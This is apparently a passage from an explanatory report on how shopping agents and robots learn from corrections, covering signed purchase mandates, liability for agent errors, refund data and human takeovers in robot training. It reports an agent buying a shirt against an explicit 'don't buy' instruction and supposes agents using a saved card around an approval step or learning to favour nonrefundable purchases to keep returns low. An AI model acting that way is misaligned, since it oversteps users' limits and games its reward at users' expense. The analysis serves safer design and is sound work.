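Even with clear rules, the parties to a dispute may disagree about what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction. The shop accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for other tasks.

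Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to help connect such records. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user asked for and approved. A digital signature lets others check who signed a record and whether anyone has altered it since. The Fortune article sets out how a full system could handle the shirt:

1. The agent's provider turns the request into limits that other systems can check, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase.
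2. The user reads and approves those limits.
3. The provider signs a record that links the limits to the user's account, the agent and this particular task.
4. The shop and the payment service check the record before they act.
5. Every party keeps linked records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

If everyone followed these steps, the shop would refuse the order and the user would have nothing to dispute. The method works well for simple limits such as "no purchase" or "at most $30", which are easier to check than judgement.

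| What the user signed | What the agent bought | What the record settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a shirt but don't buy it | A shirt | The agent exceeded its instructions | Who pays |
| Buy a warm jacket for up to $100 | A thin jacket for $90 | The agent kept to the price limit | Whether the jacket counts as warm, and who pays |
| Buy these three items for $62 | Those three items for $62 | The user approved the purchase | Whether the agent misled the user about them |

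A record can prove that the agent broke its instructions without showing whether the developer, the shop or the user should cover the loss. The record could have more legal force if the shop had agreed to check it. Section 10 also says that if two parties agree on a security procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, the one that did can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check the record for a "no purchase" instruction but didn't might therefore have to cancel the sale. However, the provision concerns errors in transmission between the parties, so a court might not extend it to an agent's decision to buy.

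OpenAI has started by requiring users to approve each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched for some US subscribers in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The payment network supplies a substitute card number, so the agent never receives the real one.

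This is a stronger safeguard than Operator had, because the payment can't go through without the check, even if the model fails to ask. It would have stopped the egg purchase if the wallet had been Operator's only way to pay. An agent logged in to a shop with a saved card might use that card instead.

Each approval also records that the user authorised the purchase. This record is useful evidence if the agent later swaps the items, but it weakens the user's case if they approved the wrong item in a hurry. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that many users approve nearly every prompt they see. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their shopping over time. Disputes would then depend less on whether the user approved a basket and more on whether the agent understood a general instruction.

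### Who should pay

Banks mostly want the customer to bear the loss. In September 2026 Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others warned customers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents. According to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, the banks' position is that a customer who authorised an agent may have to pay the charges even if the agent misunderstood the request.

Citi changed its terms in November so that everything an outside agent does with a customer's access counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. For credit cards, the hacking provision may not survive a challenge. The CFPB's rules treat purchases by someone who obtained a card through fraud as unauthorised, and they let an agreement reduce a consumer's liability below the legal limit but don't provide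 for raising it. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

The banks have a reasonable argument, since they can see what an agent spent but not what the user told it to do. They also have a commercial interest in keeping agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Bank of America says its restrictions will last while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise.

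Some retailers have banned agents from their sites. A shop that filled an order correctly can fairly say it made no mistake, but it often has to handle the return. ChatGPT Wallet also leaves returns and customer service to the shop. OpenAI says that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. That doesn't commit OpenAI to paying when its agent chooses badly, for example by buying a jacket that has no defects but that the user never wanted.

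Unlike the banks, a New York enforcement attorney argued at an industry conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Kiplinger advises users to give an agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss whoever is liable. It also reports that American Express is the only card company that protects customers against an AI's incorrect purchases, but doesn't give the terms of that protection.

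Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss by asking who could prevent each kind of harm most cheaply. She compares this to a card industry rule that moved certain losses from counterfeit cards onto whichever party had not adopted chip technology, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule could make a shop pay if it ignored a signed spending limit, or a developer pay if its agent never sent one. It would work less well for the thin jacket, because the agent could have chosen badly even if every party had followed the procedure.

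### Why refunds teach the agent so little

A refund request usually goes to the shop and a card dispute to the bank. Neither has much reason to tell the agent's developer about it, and the shop may not even know that an agent placed the order. In the EU, the buyer doesn't have to give a reason. That makes the purchase easier to reverse, but it removes most of the information the agent could learn from. The developer may have a complete record of the instruction and the purchase and never learn that the buyer returned the item.

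Passing on every return wouldn't solve the problem, because people return things for many reasons. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases and gets 20 wrong. Users return 12 of those, plus 98 of the other 980 because something didn't fit or they changed their minds. Only 12 of the 110 returns, or 11%, were due to the agent's mistakes. If the return form has a box for "my agent ordered the wrong thing", and users tick it for nine of those 12 returns and two of the other 98, then nine of the 11 ticked returns, or 82%, were due to the agent's mistakes.

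The eight mistaken purchases that nobody returned are a more serious gap in the data. Some were probably too cheap to bother returning, but others may have been perishable or nonrefundable. Refund data will therefore tend to leave out the purchases that users could not undo. An agent trained to keep returns low could learn to prefer nonrefundable tickets, because users cannot return them.

To learn from a wrong purchase, the developer needs several pieces of information that different parties hold.

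| Information | Who usually has it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The developer | Whether the purchase fitted the request |
| The options the agent compared | The developer, and partly the shop | Whether a better choice was available |
| The return or dispute | The shop or the bank | That the user was unhappy with the purchase |
| The reason | The user, and sometimes the shop | Whether the agent was at fault, and how |
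| The money and time that the user didn't get back | Mostly the user | How much weight the mistake deserves |

An order number that the shop, the payment service and the developer all recognise would link most of this. Signed mandates could provide that link, though their designers intend them mainly for disputes. The shop would then need to send back only the order number, the reason for the refund and the amount. Users should be able to refuse this sharing, since purchases can reveal a person's health, religion or finances. The simplest improvement may be for the agent to handle the return itself. It would have to ask the user what was wrong, and would record the answer in the same log as the original instruction.

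The user should also be able to report a loss when no refund is possible. Otherwise, the agent may learn nothing from a nonrefundable mistake, such as a flight booked for the wrong weekend, while learning a lot from a refundable one, such as an unwanted shirt.

### How liability changes what developers learn

Liability affects whether a developer has a reason to collect this information. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in 200 wrong and each mistake costs $40 after any refund, for an average loss of $0.20 per purchase. A check that costs the developer $0.05 per purchase and prevents half the mistakes would save $0.10, so it is worth having. But the developer directly saves money only if it bears more than half of the loss, because its share of the $0.10 saving has to exceed the $0.05 cost. It may add the check anyway to protect its reputation, but that depends on users noticing the mistakes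 and blaming the agent for them.

Making the developer liable can also produce better feedback. A user who has lost $6 may not bother to complain, but is more likely to if complaining gets the money back. The developer who handles the claim learns what was bought, why the user is claiming and how much was lost, and can compare this with the original instruction. If the card company pays instead, as Kiplinger says American Express does, the user still gets the money back, but the developer may learn nothing unless the card company passes the claim on.

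Making developers pay for every loss would cause other problems. Some users would blame the agent when they had simply changed their minds, and a developer that trained the agent on those claims would teach it the wrong lessons. Users would have less reason to give clear instructions. The developer might also make the agent ask about every purchase, which could lead users to approve without reading. Limiting claims, or having users bear a small share of the loss, would reduce these problems but protect users less.

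It may also be unclear which developer should pay. One company may train the model while another builds the shopping agent, so the company that pays the claims may be unable to retrain the model. With an agent that users run themselves, such as OpenClaw, there may be no company handling purchases. Wagman argues that clear liability would let companies insure against these losses. Insurance would help users get paid, but the developer would have little reason to fix the agent unless the insurer charged more after each mistake.

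## Robots: corrections during and after a movement

A user can usually return a mug that an agent ordered by mistake, but nobody can undo the damage when a robot drops a mug and breaks it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of up to 96 robots, describes a system that restarts a robot's crashed control program while the other robots keep working, but people still have to repair the hardware and put the objects back. The restarted program discards instructions that were calculated before the crash but arrive after it, because the arm or the objects may have moved in the meantime.

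Physical damage also happens quickly. A mug that slips from a height of one metre hits the floor in about 0.45 seconds, and from 20 centimetres in about 0.2 seconds, which is roughly the minimum time a person needs to react. A useful correction therefore often has to come during the movement, after the robot has made a mistake, such as lifting the mug too high, but before anything breaks. A person can push the arm, take over by remote control, or tell the robot afterwards what it should have done.

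### Pushing the arm

An arm that gives way to a push without learning from it returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead had the robot update its reward function while it was still moving. The robot gives each path a reward of θ·Φ(path). Φ lists features of the path, such as the cup's height and its distance from a laptop, added up over the whole movement, and θ holds a weight for each feature. When someone pushes the arm, the robot does the following:

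1. It estimates the path the person wants by bending its planned path in the direction of the push.
2. It updates the weights: θ(new) = θ(old) + α·[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)], where α sets how much one push counts.
3. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

Suppose a robot carries a cup 60 centimetres above a table and the user wants it at 40. A simple reward for carrying the cup at height *h*, in metres, is θ*h* − (*h* − 0.6)², where θ starts at 0 and the second term represents everything else that favours 60 centimetres. The best height is then 0.6 + θ/2. The user pushes the cup down to 40 centimetres, which changes the height feature by −0.2. If α is 1, θ becomes −0.2 and the robot continues at 50 centimetres. A second push down to 40 lowers θ to −0.3 and the height to 45. Each push halves the remaining distance to 40 centimetres, whereas an arm that yielded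 without learning would return to 60 every time. If the cup slips at 45 centimetres, it lands with a quarter less energy than it would have from 60.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People pushed the learning robot less, and with less force, than an arm that only gave way, and its path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other arm's at 1.7, though they didn't find the learning robot easier to predict. However, the researchers showed the participants which path to aim for and gave the robot the relevant features in advance. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn from a clear correction, but not that it can discover a preference its designers hadn't thought of. It also doesn't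 establish when the new weights should apply to later tasks.

Someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident, and the update would then teach the robot that tilting is good. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) therefore had the robot change only the weight of the feature that the person most probably meant to correct, which in practice was the one that changed most. If a push changes the height by 0.2 and the tilt by 0.05 on comparable scales, the robot updates only the weight for height. The person can correct the tilt with another push. The rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

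### Taking over the controls

A person can take over with a remote control and show the robot a whole recovery. This is useful because a robot trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of what to do after a small error. A gripper that ends up a centimetre to the left of a socket may drift further off.

*HIL-UMI* (2026) describes an earlier method, DAgger, that addresses this. The robot acts, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and developers add these examples to the demonstrations and retrain the robot. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly, and the robot learns to imitate what the person did.

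Imitation tends to hold the robot to the skill of the person it copies. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with a reward in a system called HIL-SERL:

1. A person operates the robot to provide examples of success and failure, which train a classifier to recognise a finished task. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
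2. The robot practises, and the person takes over when it gets stuck or heads for a state it could not recover from.
3. The system saves the person's actions in two stores, one with the demonstrations and one with the robot's practice. The robot's own actions go only into the practice store.
4. Each round of training draws half its examples from each store. It moves the estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s* towards *r* + γ·*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the reward for finishing, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the robot's next action and γ discounts later rewards. The robot learns to prefer actions with high values.

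Drawing equally from both stores gives takeovers extra influence. If the demonstration store holds 5,000 steps and the practice store 50,000, training uses each takeover step about 11 times as often as each of the robot's own steps. But the robot doesn't have to copy the person, because it can discover that another movement earns the reward sooner.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. The table gives success rates over 100 trials for five of the tasks.

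| Task | Training time for HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

These results are excellent, although 100 successes in 100 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The share of time a person controlled the robot also fell to zero during training, while under HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently. The perfect scores in the final tests make it unlikely that takeovers fell because the supervisor had stopped paying attention.

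The takeovers were more useful in some tasks than in others. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard part, but it flipped an object in a pan every time. In another task, the robot used a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues judged live correction impractical for this task, so the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and the results of its own attempts. It could learn by trial and error because people can rebuild a fallen tower.

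### From the laboratory to fleets

Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to larger models that learn many tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the robot finishes its task. During training, each recorded action is labeled "positive" if it made enough progress by this estimate and "negative" if it didn't. Actions that a person takes during a takeover are always labeled "positive". When the robot works, it receives the "positive" label as an instruction and produces actions of that kind.

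With practice and takeovers, the robot completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and failed about half as often. It also ran an espresso machine for 13 hours. Each round of training for box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. But in a separate test on folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot reached a success rate above 90% and became 50% more productive without any takeovers. Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections mainly fix large mistakes, while practice improves finer points such as speed.

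Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model on 16 robots at once. In four hours, the robots collected about 60 hours of experience in stocking shelves, making tea and six other tasks. The model scored 0.95 on average and 0.91 on the four longest tasks, where a version of the π∗0.6 method scored 0.77 and HG-DAgger scored 0.73. On those four tasks, a step that needed a second try earned half a point, so the score is not simply a success rate.

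*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports the gains from corrections and from later practice separately. Across five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone, robots trained on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Takeovers raised the average to 81.0%. It then rose to 97.3% with practice in which people no longer corrected the robots, but only reset the objects and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

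In that last stage, the system takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed attempt, looks for similar moments in successful attempts, and trains more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. In a test with 16 robots, switching this search off reduced success at packing a phone from 86.7% to 64.2%. The failures therefore helped even though nobody had shown the robots how to correct them.

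The human operators succeeded in about 81% of attempts, almost exactly the average for robots trained on their takeovers. One would expect imitation to stop improving at about that level, though the match may be a coincidence. As more robots were added, gains from takeovers levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third, perhaps because people could not watch so many robots well. The robots still needed corrections to get started, and the final method made performance worse on two tasks when only eight robots supplied the experience.

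Some corrections come after the attempt has failed. *PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to approach components on old computer motherboards so that another program could remove them. When an attempt failed, an operator immediately took over and finished the approach from where the arm had stopped. Training used the operator's recovery but did not imitate the failed attempt. The arm succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, compared with 54 after ordinary fine-tuning. Success meant reaching a suitable position, so these figures don't show how many components came out undamaged.

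### Lessons from near misses

When a supervisor takes over, the robot learns that someone judged trouble to be near, and it can learn to avoid the danger without first causing damage. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 movements would break something, and the supervisor stops 90% of those. The robot gets 36 lessons from near misses and four from breakages. Without the supervisor, the same 40 lessons would have required 40 breakages.

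Suppose the supervisor also takes over in 5% of the 960 harmless movements. That adds 48 needless takeovers, so only 36 of the 84 takeovers, or 43%, prevent damage. Nobody can tell which ones, because they can't see what would have happened without the takeover. A robot that copies every takeover may therefore become too cautious.

A robot that learns from rewards can mistake a rescue for its own success. Suppose the robot moves a cup towards the edge of a table, and the supervisor takes over and finishes the task 50 steps later. If the reward shrinks by 1% per step, the robot's bad move may appear to be worth about 60% of the full reward, although the robot would have received nothing without help. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot during long takeovers, because its value estimates then become too high, especially early in training. They found that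 short, specific corrections worked better.

Developers can also use the robot's own action as a negative example. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trains the robot to prefer the person's action to its own. This method uses a near miss more directly than imitation does, but if the person takes over needlessly, the robot learns to avoid a harmless action.

### Late, tired and inconsistent supervisors

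If a supervisor takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 50 centimetres per second travels another 25 centimetres. Developers can reduce the risk of damage by limiting the arm's speed and force. Luo and colleagues used a controller that kept contact forces safe while the robot practised, and a computer the robot had assembled started up normally. Such limits help protect a part from being pressed too hard, but they don't help once the robot has dropped it.

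The takeover can also be clumsy. Amin and colleagues label all of a person's actions as positive, while acknowledging that even experts don't correct consistently. The problem is worse for humanoid robots, because the person's hands and the robot's may be in different positions when the person takes over, so the first movements may only align them. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers as data of mixed quality and uses estimated values to separate real recoveries from these adjustments.

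Tired supervisors miss more dangerous movements. If the supervisor in the earlier example stopped only half of them, there would be 20 near misses and 20 breakages. Most HIL-SERL training runs lasted no more than two and a half hours, so they don't show how well people watch at the end of a working day. *Value as Memory* (2026) mentions systems that share operators among many robots or call for help only when necessary. These systems need less human attention, but the robot has to recognise trouble in time, which Trinh and colleagues' game-playing agents often failed to do.

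By preventing breakages, a good supervisor also keeps them out of the training data, so the robot may learn where people tend to intervene without learning how bad the accident would have been. The outcome labels don't supply this information either. In the reward that Amin and colleagues use, a failed attempt at a given task receives the same penalty whether the robot ran out of time or dropped something. This reward doesn't favor working more slowly if that raises the chance of running out of time by as much as it lowers the chance of a breakage.

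Wang and colleagues fill part of the gap by having people deliberately guide robots into failures and adding the recordings to the training data. This is affordable when the robots handle cartons and fruit. For valuable objects, developers could use cheap copies, provided the copies slip and break in much the same way as the originals.

### Speaking up afterwards

A spoken correction needs no special equipment, but it usually comes too late to stop the movement. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, studied a simulated arm that received written instructions. If there are two cubes and the instruction is "grasp the cube", the arm may reach for the red one. A simulated instructor then adds "actually, the green". The system joins the correction to the original instruction, so the robot still has the information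 that it should grasp a cube.

The robot has to carry out the combined instruction starting from the situation it has created. If it has pushed the wrong cube across the table, it must find a path to the right one with the objects in their new places. Röder and Eppe included corrections in half of the practice runs. The robot learned to reach for and push objects after a correction, though pushing with three objects on the table took millions of simulated steps. Corrections such as "not the red one" were slightly harder to learn than ones that named the right object. With two objects, the robot could succeed by switching to the other one whenever it heard a correction, so the tests with three are better evidence that it used the words in the correction.

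The robot earned its reward by reaching or pushing the right object, so the correction only had to redirect it. The robot didn't have to put the wrong object back. If the first push had sent a glass off the table, the robot could still have earned the full reward by pushing the right object afterwards. A user would probably want it to stop and deal with the broken glass.

A correction can also be about how a robot acts. Someone may say "no, gently" after a robot has wiped spilled almonds off a table so hard that they scattered. The robot then has to work out whether to be gentle when wiping almonds, when wiping this table, or always. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) studies this problem in an abstract version of the task, with coloured shapes standing for the things to wipe.

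Suppose the agent acts on a red square and the teacher says "no, do it quickly". The rule could apply to red things, to squares or only to red squares. For each possible rule, the agent counts the evidence for it, α, and against it, β, and believes the rule with probability α/(α + β). If both counts start at 1, the correction raises all three probabilities to 2/3. If the agent later acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", the probability that all red things need quick action falls to 1/2, while the other two stay at 2/3. The agent also learns something about what the teacher's words mean, because "no, gently" implies that its last action was not gentle.

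Appelgren and Lascarides assume that the teacher is always right and comments on every action. A real user may say nothing after a wipe that was too rough but happened to do no damage. A robot that treated silence as approval would then count the rough wipe as evidence against the rule it needed to learn.
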